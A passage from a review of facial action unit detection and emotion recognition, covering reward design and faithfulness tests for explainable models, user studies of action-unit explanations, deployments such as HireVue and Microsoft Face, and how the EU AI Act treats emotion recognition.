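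However, the formula adds separate scores for the units and the emotion and has no term for the connection between them. An answer that gets both right earns the full 3, even if the network chose "anger" because of the man's clenched fist.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, rewarded location instead. Their model includes the coordinates of up to three boxes in its reasoning, and earns more when the boxes overlap the regions of units that a detector found in the same face. On RAF-DB this gave the following results:

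| Training | Emotion accuracy | Overlap with detected unit regions |
|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 89.0% | 46.7% |
| Plus rewards for the correct label and format | 90.2% | 43.5% |
| Plus the reward for boxes | 92.8% | 60.2% |

In the second row, rewarding only the label and format made the labels better but the boxes worse. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was drifting toward shortcuts. The box reward reversed the decline, and the boxes also improved when they measured overlap with regions from OpenFace, which they hadn't used in training.

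Lin and colleagues call this overlap visual faithfulness, but it measures agreement with a detector. The model writes the boxes as numbers in its text. It doesn't crop the image or restrict itself to what is inside them, so it can draw an accurate box around the mouth and still base the label on the eyes. The reward also compares each box with whichever active unit is nearest, so a box around the lip corners earns the same reward whether the text calls the movement AU12 or AU15.

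The written examples used to train this model show how easily an explanation can be written to fit a label. A language model received a face and its detected action units and wrote an argument for an emotion. If the emotion didn't match the dataset's label, Lin and colleagues removed it from the options and had the model write an argument for another, until it reached the one that matched. They think this produces more faithful explanations than supplying the label directly. But the same face and units could yield arguments for two or three emotions, and only the last argument went into the training data.

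In *ActFER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model enlarge parts of the face, such as the mouth and chin, before answering. An enlarged crop is at least new input that could affect the answer. During training, they compared answers to the same image with and without zooming to find out when zooming helped. The action units that their reward treated as correct came from a language model that had read another model's description of the face, so a high reward partly reflects agreement between language models.

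| System | Source of the units used in training | F1 on DISFA | Accuracy on RAF-DB |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLA, from Li and colleagues | GPT-4V for the descriptions, human coders for DISFA | 0.65 | 92.1% |
| *FEALLM* | Aff-Wild2 labels | 0.43* | 70.0%* |
| *Facial-R1* | Labels in existing datasets | 0.73 | 92.1% |
| TAG, from Lin and colleagues | A unit detector | – | 92.8% |
| ActFER, from Liu and colleagues | Language models | 0.58* | – |

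(An asterisk marks a model that had no training on that dataset.)

The score of 0.73 is higher than the 0.66 of the best specialised detector in the OpenFace comparison, although the two tests may have used different frames. So a language model can now name action units about as accurately as dedicated software.

### General-purpose models

Models without special training vary widely in how well they identify action units. In the tests for *FEALLM*, several older open models averaged an F1 below 0.06 on action units. The scoring program searched the answers for unit names, so a model that wrote "raised cheeks" without the code may have received no credit. In *Facial-R1*, GPT-4o scored 0.57 on DISFA and 0.60 on BP4D, about the same as OpenFace 3.0 trained on units alone, while the open model Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.22 and 0.17. The newer and smaller Qwen3VL-4B scored about 0.38 on DISFA in tests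 by Liu and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 on emotion labels but not on action units. GPT-5 labelled 74% of RAF-DB faces correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 66%. Models trained for the task score much higher, at 92% or more. These figures depend a good deal on the prompt. Lin and colleagues measured 56.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RAF-DB, whereas *Facial-R1* reports 34.3% for the same model.

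In October 2026, Kataria and colleagues still described general models as weak at detecting small facial movements, but the models they named, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, were no longer the newest. Newer models may do much better. Better detection would make the first link, from image to action units, more reliable, but it wouldn't show that a model used the units it named.

### Overlap scores and AI judges

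Most evaluations of these explanations compare them with a reference text, usually using ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences. If the reference is "the brows are lowered and the lips are tight, so the person looks angry", an explanation with "raised" in place of "lowered" still shares 13 of the 14 words (93%), although it describes a different expression.

Li and colleagues found that several models had nearly the same ROUGE scores although some recognised units better than others, so they proposed adding the recognition score to the ROUGE score. One of their own experiments suggests that the ROUGE half contributes little. When they removed EmoLA's ordinary image input and left only a single summary of the facial landmarks, emotion accuracy fell from 64.5% to 41.2%, but the ROUGE score for the emotion descriptions fell only from 31.7 to 29.9.

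Low word overlap can be misleading too. Kataria and colleagues asked people to describe 531 videos that Gemini had also described, and the average ROUGE score between the human and Gemini descriptions was 0.14. On a measure of similarity in meaning, they scored 0.45, compared with 0.38 for two people describing the same video. But a person and Gemini describing different videos still scored 0.30 on that measure, so neither measure separates right descriptions from wrong ones very sharply.

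The reference text also affects the score. The model in *Facial-R1* got a ROUGE score of 37.3, against 32.3 for GPT-4o. An earlier version of the same model had written the reference texts, with the correct labels supplied, before people inspected a selection, so some of the advantage may come from a shared style. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the 300 starting examples, also judged the explanations. It gave the *Facial-R1* model's explanations 6.09 out of 10 and GPT-4o's 5.80.

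Lin and colleagues asked five people, two of them experts, to compare TAG's answers with those of an untrained Qwen model. The people preferred TAG in 66% of cases and Qwen in 13%. GPT-5 chose TAG in 72% of cases and rated its "visual faithfulness" 4.65 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for Qwen. The judges could see the face and both answers, and the people were told to consider whether the label was right, which favoured the more accurate model. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and these results are good evidence of the former but not the latter.

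Kataria and colleagues test faithfulness by hiding the moments and facial regions of a video that an explanation points to. They count the explanation as faithful if hiding these parts changes the prediction more than hiding random parts does. This tests when and where the evidence appeared, but not whether it was a particular action unit, such as a raised cheek. Huynh and colleagues designed their system, FACR, to test the action units themselves.

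### How FACR works

FACR gives each action unit in a face a score between 0 and 1 and predicts the emotion or pain label from this layer of scores, which makes it a kind of concept bottleneck. A researcher can remove a unit by setting its score to 0 and recalculating the prediction.

The system also needs a list of which units should matter for which label, which Huynh and colleagues call a causal graph. For each emotion, the graph lists the units that are supposed causes and whether each counts for or against the emotion. They estimated most of the emotion entries with a regression on AffectNet photographs and FABA's GPT-4V labels, filled gaps from EMFACS, and took the entries for pain from the PSPI formula. "Causal" overstates what the regression shows, since it only finds units that tend to occur with a label in the data.

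Training then adds two penalties to the usual ones for wrong labels and wrong units. Both compare the score for a label before and after removing a unit:

penalty for a causal unit = max(0, margin − direction × (score before − score after))

penalty for an irrelevant unit = (score before − score after)²

In an example with invented numbers, the margin is 1 and a face has a happiness score of 2.0. The graph lists AU12 as a cause of happiness, with direction +1. Removing AU12 lowers the score to 1.4, a drop of 0.6, so the penalty is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. The graph lists the nose wrinkler, AU9, as irrelevant. Removing only AU9 lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.7, so the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. Training therefore pushes the model to rely more on AU12 and less on AU9.

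The first penalty, as written, also applies to causal units that the face doesn't show. If a woman smiles without raising her cheeks, her AU6 score should be close to 0, so setting it to 0 changes almost nothing and the model incurs nearly the full penalty. The model could reduce this penalty by giving AU6 a higher score than her cheeks justify. The penalty for wrong units discourages this, but the two penalties conflict whenever a face doesn't match the list.

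### Results on pain

Huynh and colleagues first tested FACR on the UNBC-McMaster pain videos, with 48,398 frames from 25 people. For each person, they trained a model on the other 24 and tested it on that person. The model had to distinguish frames with a PSPI above 0 from the rest. For comparison, they trained the same model without the two new penalties.

| Measure | Without the penalties | With them |
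|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the six PSPI units | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Removing a causal unit moves the score the right way | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Removing an irrelevant unit barely moves it | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Pain detection (AUC, another name for AUROC) | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The first column shows a risk for bottlenecks in general. The model had a layer of unit scores trained to match human codes, and the pain label it had to predict was derived from six of those units. Yet it relied almost entirely on other units, and detected pain slightly better that way. Units that often accompany pain may have been easier to detect, or the scores may have carried information about more than the units they were named after. An explanation such as "pain, because of AU4" from such a model would usually have misinformed the reader.

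With the penalties, a bit more than half of the units the model relied on matched the formula, though detection got slightly worse. Training on every frame instead of every fourth also raised agreement, from 0.19 to 0.66 at an earlier setting, while detection stayed the same. A model can therefore become more faithful without becoming more accurate, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. Results varied widely between people, partly because some showed pain in more than half of their frames and others in almost none.

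The list of six units only approximates the PSPI formula. PSPI uses only the higher of AU6 and AU7, but FACR's training requires the pain score to fall when either one is removed, and its agreement measure counts both as correct reasons. A stricter test would use the intensities in each frame to work out which units determined the PSPI.

### Results on emotion, and a scrambled graph

For emotion recognition, Huynh and colleagues trained on AffectNet and tested on Aff-Wild2, with six emotions and neutral. They compared several versions of the graph, including one with the lists of action units shuffled between emotions.

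| Version | Agreement with the graph's units | Named units active in the face | Macro-F1 for emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned graph | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Learned graph, without the penalties | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Scrambled graph | 0.71 with the scrambled graph, 0.44 with the original | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| EMFACS graph | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

(Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the seven labels.)

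The model in the first row relied on most of the units its graph listed, but only about a quarter of them were active in the face. Replacing the learned emotion entries with EMFACS raised that share to 0.59. Much of this gain came from the graph, since a model with the EMFACS graph but no penalties reached 0.50.

Happy faces also raise the average considerably. They made up 64% of the frames in a breakdown by emotion, and 78% of the units that the EMFACS version named for them were active. The share was 30% for sadness, 10% for fear and 8% for disgust. These low figures may be partly due to Aff-Wild2 having codes for only twelve units and lacking some that the textbook faces require, such as AU9 for disgust. The figure for fear is unreliable because it comes from only 24 frames.

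The scrambled graph is the most informative control. Suppose the shuffle gave happiness the units for anger. Training would push the model to base "happiness" on lowered brows and tight lips. Its explanation, "happiness, because of AU4 and AU23", could be faithful, since removing either unit would lower the happiness score, but it would be wrong about what happiness looks like. Huynh and colleagues use this control to show that the graph affects the model, and they state that the method is faithful to whatever structure it receives.

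Training a model to agree with EMFACS likewise makes its explanations consistent with Ekman's mapping from units to emotions. High agreement afterwards shows that the training worked, but it doesn't test the mapping. Huynh and colleagues call EMFACS a verified graph and treat it as the counterpart of PSPI, but EMFACS contains predictions about emotion, and nobody calculated the labels in Aff-Wild2 from it. PSPI's units are correct by definition because the pain label is calculated from them.

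Recognition scores could help to choose between mappings, because a model forced to follow a bad mapping should recognise emotions less well. Here the scrambled graph had a slightly higher macro-F1 than EMFACS. This is little evidence against EMFACS, because all the scores are very low and vary between training runs. But a developer looking only at recognition scores wouldn't have noticed that the graph was scrambled.

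Huynh and colleagues also ran EmoLA on the same frames. EmoLA named 4.5 units per face, and 51% of them were active, compared with 59% for FACR with EMFACS. EmoLA found 52% of the active units, while FACR found 37%. In one smiling face, annotators coded AU6, AU12 and AU25. FACR named AU6 and AU12, and EmoLA named all three plus AU26. Huynh and colleagues count AU25 against EmoLA because it isn't on the EMFACS list for happiness, although the lips were parted. For a reader who wants to know what the face looked like, EmoLA's description is arguably better. It is unknown whether EmoLA used any of those units, because it has no unit scores to set to 0.

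### From scores to sentences

Huynh and colleagues added a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that receives FACR's unit scores and writes a short explanation. They first trained it to name the active units freely. When they removed a unit that the graph listed as a cause, its name disappeared from the text only 6% of the time. The language model had learned which units usually appear together and with which emotion, so it kept writing "AU12" after the AU12 score had gone to 0.

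To fix this, they added a gate that makes a unit's name less likely to appear when its score is below 0.5, with a stronger effect at lower scores. They also made the sentence use the emotion FACR had predicted. With these changes, 62% of removals changed the text as they should. Some of the others failed because the text had never named the unit. When they removed an irrelevant unit, the causal units stayed in the text 64% of the time.

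The gate makes the wording depend on the unit scores, but not on how much those scores influence the label. The explanation can name a unit with a score of 0.9 even if the classifier gives it hardly any weight, and only the two training penalties make that less likely. One typical explanation lists AU12, AU24 and AU26 as characteristic of happiness. AU24 presses the lips together and AU26 drops the jaw. They are an unusual combination for a smile, and neither is part of the textbook configuration for happiness.

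An ordinary language model scored similarly to FACR without any faithfulness training. Huynh and colleagues gave the same Qwen model a list of units as text, then removed one unit and asked again. Its predictions changed when the graph required it 57% of the time and stayed the same when required 72% of the time. FACR scored 62% and 64%, although its figures measure changes in the explanation, while Qwen's measure changes in the predicted emotion. Qwen was presumably trained on many texts that link AU6 and AU12 to happiness, so it can apply these associations without faithfulness training. Huynh and colleagues accept that FACR's advantage isn't greater self-consistency. They argue that its design enforces the connection and lets researchers audit the whole path from image to label, whereas the ordinary model is given the units.

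The audit changes unit scores, not pixels, so it doesn't test how the program gets those scores from the image. If FACR's AU12 score responds to visible teeth, the explanation can pass every test and still be wrong about why the program called the face happy. Huynh and colleagues leave image edits for later work. They also describe the emotion results as preliminary. The language model is small and fills in a template, and recognition is well below that of systems built for accuracy. Nobody yet knows whether the same constraints would hold in a model that writes freely and labels emotions well.

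## Explanations in users' hands and systems in use

An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping the person reading it. Few studies have shown action units to ordinary users and measured the effect. In the most thorough, *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) divided 280 people recruited online into seven groups. One group saw photographs of faces with no explanation. Three groups saw the output of LIME, SHAP or a saliency map, general methods for marking the parts of an image that influenced a network. The other three saw action units as text ("Inner Brow Raiser, Lips Part"), as outlines around parts of the face, or as both.

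All participants first studied 14 posed faces, with one correct and one incorrect prediction for each of six emotions and neutral. They then saw 28 everyday photographs, half of which the network had labelled wrongly. The researchers hid the network's label and asked participants what emotion each face showed and what the network would predict.

Correct answers to the second question measured understanding. Comparing the two answers measured "appropriate trust". Participants scored a point for giving the same answer twice when the network was right about a face, or different answers when it was wrong.

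| What participants saw | Predicted the label better than people with no explanation | More appropriate trust than people with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Action units as text | Yes | Yes |
| Action units as text and outlines | Yes | Yes |
| Action units as outlines | No | Yes |
| LIME, SHAP or a saliency map | No | No |

People given action units became better at telling when the network would go wrong, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the system.

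The text may have helped because the network that listed the action units received the emotion network's scores as part of its input. Suppose the emotion network labels a frowning woman as happy. The list will then probably include the lip corner puller, whether or not her lip corners moved. A participant who has learned that this unit goes with happiness can work out the hidden label, see that the woman is frowning, and correctly give two different answers. But most products already show the label, so anyone could catch the same error by comparing it with the face.

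No group saw the label, a confidence score or the network's second choice, which are all simpler than a list of action units and might have worked as well. No group read a text explanation without action units either. Text worked better than outlines for predicting the label, so some of the benefit may have come from using words rather than from the action units.

The trust measure is also lenient, because participants can score a point while misjudging both the emotion on the face and the network's prediction. For example, if the network labels a sad face angry, a participant who sees fear and expects the network to predict surprise still scores a point.

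### Learning to work the software

An earlier experiment used a system in which the action units determined the label. In *I think you need help! Here's why* (Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues, 2024), 20 people steered a dot across a grid, avoiding enemies that moved at random, while a camera filmed their faces. When most of the emotions the software inferred over two seconds were negative or surprise, it offered a hint showing the enemies' next moves.

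All the players knew the software used emotions to trigger hints. Ten of them also watched a five-minute video about which emotions and action units mattered, and could click a button to see the units behind a label. These ten triggered 2.76 hints per map on average, compared with 0.66 for the others, and had 0.32 collisions instead of 0.99. Their final scores and completion rates weren't significantly better, perhaps because avoiding enemies took extra moves.

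These players had clearly learned to control the software. In a second game, where only facial expressions could move the dot, they scored 53.8 on average, and the other players scored 26.7. But a player who scowls to get a hint may not be angry. Once people know which movements the software responds to, they can make them on purpose, and the emotion label becomes less informative about what they feel. This would matter a good deal in a job interview, but it hardly matters in a game, where the face can serve as a switch. In a separate pilot study, the researchers found no significant difference in performance between the facial trigger and an ordinary button.

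The video also told players how long to hold an expression, so a note such as "look annoyed for two seconds if you want a hint" might have helped as much as the action units did. The statistical tests on hints and collisions seem to treat 180 runs of the game as independent, although only 20 people played them, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

Players who received explanations reported more trust and accepted more hints. Accepting the hints was sensible because they contained information that players couldn't get otherwise, but this doesn't show that players would have rejected a wrong emotion label.

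### More trust or better judgement

If a program's labels are right half the time, a person who trusts it completely and accepts every label will be wrong half the time. An explanation that only raises trust can make this worse.

*XFERa*, by Macchiarulo, De Carolis and colleagues, describes a system that seems at risk of justifying its own mistakes. A network labels the face, and the system looks up the action units associated with that label. It keeps the ones that a detector found in regions where the network's heat map was strong, and GPT-4 writes an explanation from the label and these units. If the network calls a sad man angry, the system considers only the units for anger, so the explanation is almost bound to support the mistake.

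Of the 22 people who saw examples of the output, 77% gave the highest rating for how much the explanations increased their confidence in the model. The study had no comparison group, and participants didn't have to decide whether to accept a label. Full confidence would have been a mistake, because the network classified only 66% of faces correctly in a test on a new collection of photographs.

Explanations can also be clearer without raising trust. Kaya ter Burg's 2021 thesis, *Explaining DNN Based Facial Expression Classifications*, explained a network through facial measurements, such as the distance between eye and eyebrow. People preferred these explanations to those for an ordinary image network. The published study, *Comparing Approaches for Explaining DNN-Based Facial Expression Classifications* (ter Burg and Kaya, 2022), found no significant difference in answers to the questions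 about trust. Facial measurements are an obvious alternative to action units, but none of the studies here compares the two.

The clearest case of users noticing a bad reason involves heat maps. In *Unraveling ML models of emotion with NOVA*, Heimerl, Weitz and colleagues (2022) gave 53 people, most with no machine learning experience, 254 labelled faces. Participants had five minutes to find wrong labels and five more to find correct ones. Some saw only the labels, while others also saw confidence scores, LIME highlights or both.

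The groups didn't differ significantly in trust and were about equally sure that they understood the network. But only people with LIME highlights noticed that the network had used the background to label one face "happy". The label was correct, so looking at the face alone would not have exposed the problem. People who saw only labels, or labels with confidence scores, tended to assume that the network used the same cues as they did, such as raised mouth corners.

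The explanation "AU12 present" would probably have strengthened that assumption. FACS has no code for a background, so a list of action units can't include it. A heat map can show the background, but not which way a brow moved. It would be useful to give people both kinds of explanation and count the errors they catch, but none of these studies did so.

### Systems that stop at movement

Some uses of facial analysis don't require an emotion label. People with Parkinson's disease often move their faces less, a symptom called hypomimia. Almushrafy (2026), in *Interpretable Temporal Facial-Region Motion Analysis for In-the-Wild Parkinson's Disease Video Classification*, tried to detect signs of the disease in public YouTube videos. The program divides the face into 14 regions and measures how each one's position, size and shape change between frames. A classifier then uses summaries of this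 motion, such as its variability and peak.

On 166 test videos, the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.826, the average of its accuracy on people with Parkinson's and its accuracy on everyone else. Only 21 of the videos showed people whom the dataset labels as having signs of the disease, so one more mistake among them would lower the result by about 2.4 percentage points. The dataset generally lacks information about medication and depression, which could affect how much people move their faces. Almushrafy presents the work as a benchmark study, not a diagnostic tool.

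Reduced movement is itself a symptom of Parkinson's disease. Diagnosing the disease from it is still an inference, but a neurologist can check that inference by examining the person, and no comparable examination exists for anger.

This program doesn't use action units. Its regions have only numbers, such as "Region 07", because the available documentation doesn't confirm which part of the face each one covers. A doctor who reads that Region 07 moved too little wouldn't know where to look. Action unit names would be an improvement, and Almushrafy cites other studies that have linked action units to hypomimia and clinical scores.

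Action units are also suited to assessing facial paralysis, since a clinician wants to know how far each side of the face can move. An animator can use AU12 to make a character smile without deciding what the character feels.

A system that detects facial movements without inferring emotion can still be used in harmful ways. In 2020, a Canon subsidiary installed doors at its Beijing office that opened when someone smiled, according to Northeastern Global News. The software only had to detect a smile, and it may have done this well. But staff had to smile to get through the door whatever they felt, so managers would have been wrong to count the smiles as evidence of high morale.

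### Systems that go on to emotion

Shen (2026), in *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop*, lists job interviews, classrooms, airport security and cars among the settings where emotion recognition is in use. The hint game is a small, well-documented example of the same practice of inferring feelings from faces, and it adds the inference that a person who looks upset wants help. In hiring, the added inference is about how well the person would do the job.

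HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, used to analyze candidates' faces in some of its automated assessments. In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped doing so in new assessments. It said this was mainly because its research had found that visual analysis no longer added much to predictions of job performance as its analysis of candidates' language improved.

Microsoft's reasons were closer to the scientific dispute. In June 2022 the company announced that it would retire the features of its Face service that inferred emotional states. It cited the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of emotions, the difficulty of generalising across uses, regions and demographic groups, and privacy concerns. Better descriptions of facial movements would not have resolved any of these objections. Microsoft also retired the service's "smile" attribute, even though a smile is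 a facial movement rather than an emotional state.

### The line in European law

The EU AI Act distinguishes detecting an expression from inferring an emotion. Recital 18, which DATUREX reproduces, lists smiles, frowns, hand movements and raised voices as examples of detection alone.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* quotes the full wording. One reason the Act gives for its caution is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* includes this passage.

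The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. Most of the examples below come from CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The first example applies the recital to Canon's doors.

| Use | Position under the Act |
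|---|---|
| A door that opens when someone smiles | Probably not emotion recognition, if the software infers nothing more |
| A system that detects fatigue in pilots | Not emotion recognition, because fatigue counts as a physical state |
| A call centre that tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice | Banned |
| Emotion recognition during recruitment or university admission tests | Banned |
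| A call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice | Outside the ban, but high-risk |

According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines also allow employees to use emotion recognition for training, provided that the results don't reach those responsible for HR and can't affect assessment or promotion.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and was still in force in late 2026. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, which follows the amended text, gives a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Emotion recognition outside the ban, for example in advertising, counts as high-risk, and people exposed to it must be told. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to meet requirements for accuracy, documentation and human oversight, which a July 2026 amendment postponed to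 2 December 2027.

This legal line differs from the scientific one. The Act treats pain as a physical state, so its definition of emotion recognition excludes a program that infers pain from AU4 and AU7 but includes one that infers anger from the same movements, even though both programs go beyond the visible movement.

The exceptions to the workplace ban also depend on a system's purpose, not on its accuracy or how well it is explained. A company therefore can't make a banned anger detector legal by adding a list of action units.

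### Contesting a label

Suppose an insurer that the ban doesn't cover uses software to label customers' emotions on video calls. The software labels one claimant "angry, 0.87", and the insurer sends her claim for extra checks. She can say that she wasn't angry, but she has nothing specific to dispute.

If the insurer also gives her the video frame and the output "AU4 and AU7 present", she may be able to show that the software mistook a permanent crease for a lowered brow, which a FACS coder could check. The action units help her here because they let her find an error in how the software identified movement from the image.

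The listed action units may work against her if she did lower her brows and tighten her eyelids. The coder will confirm both movements, and the insurer may take this as confirmation that she was angry. But she could have been squinting at a small screen, and the list doesn't include the false alarm rate among the insurer's customers.

Shen's art installation demonstrates this relabelling. It prompts visitors to smile, measures the curve of their mouths and compares it with a threshold that the artist chose by hand. The screen also shows a percentage next to the word "Happy", but this is the software's confidence that a person is in front of the camera. The piece shows how easily a real measurement can make a label seem credible even when it doesn't support that label, though Shen hasn't yet studied how visitors respond.

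The claimant has a further problem if the explanation isn't faithful. Her label may have depended on her raised voice or the room behind her, in which case she could prove that her brow wasn't lowered and the label would stay the same. She would be better off if the insurer had to recalculate the label without AU4 and show her the result.

According to Eduverse, the Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority and obtain an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk systems. For this claimant, a useful explanation would include the frame, the rule that mapped her facial movements to "angry", and the rule's error rate on calls like hers. The insurer should also ask what she was feeling. None of the user studies asked people to challenge a label software had given their own face, so there is no direct evidence yet that action units would help them succeed.
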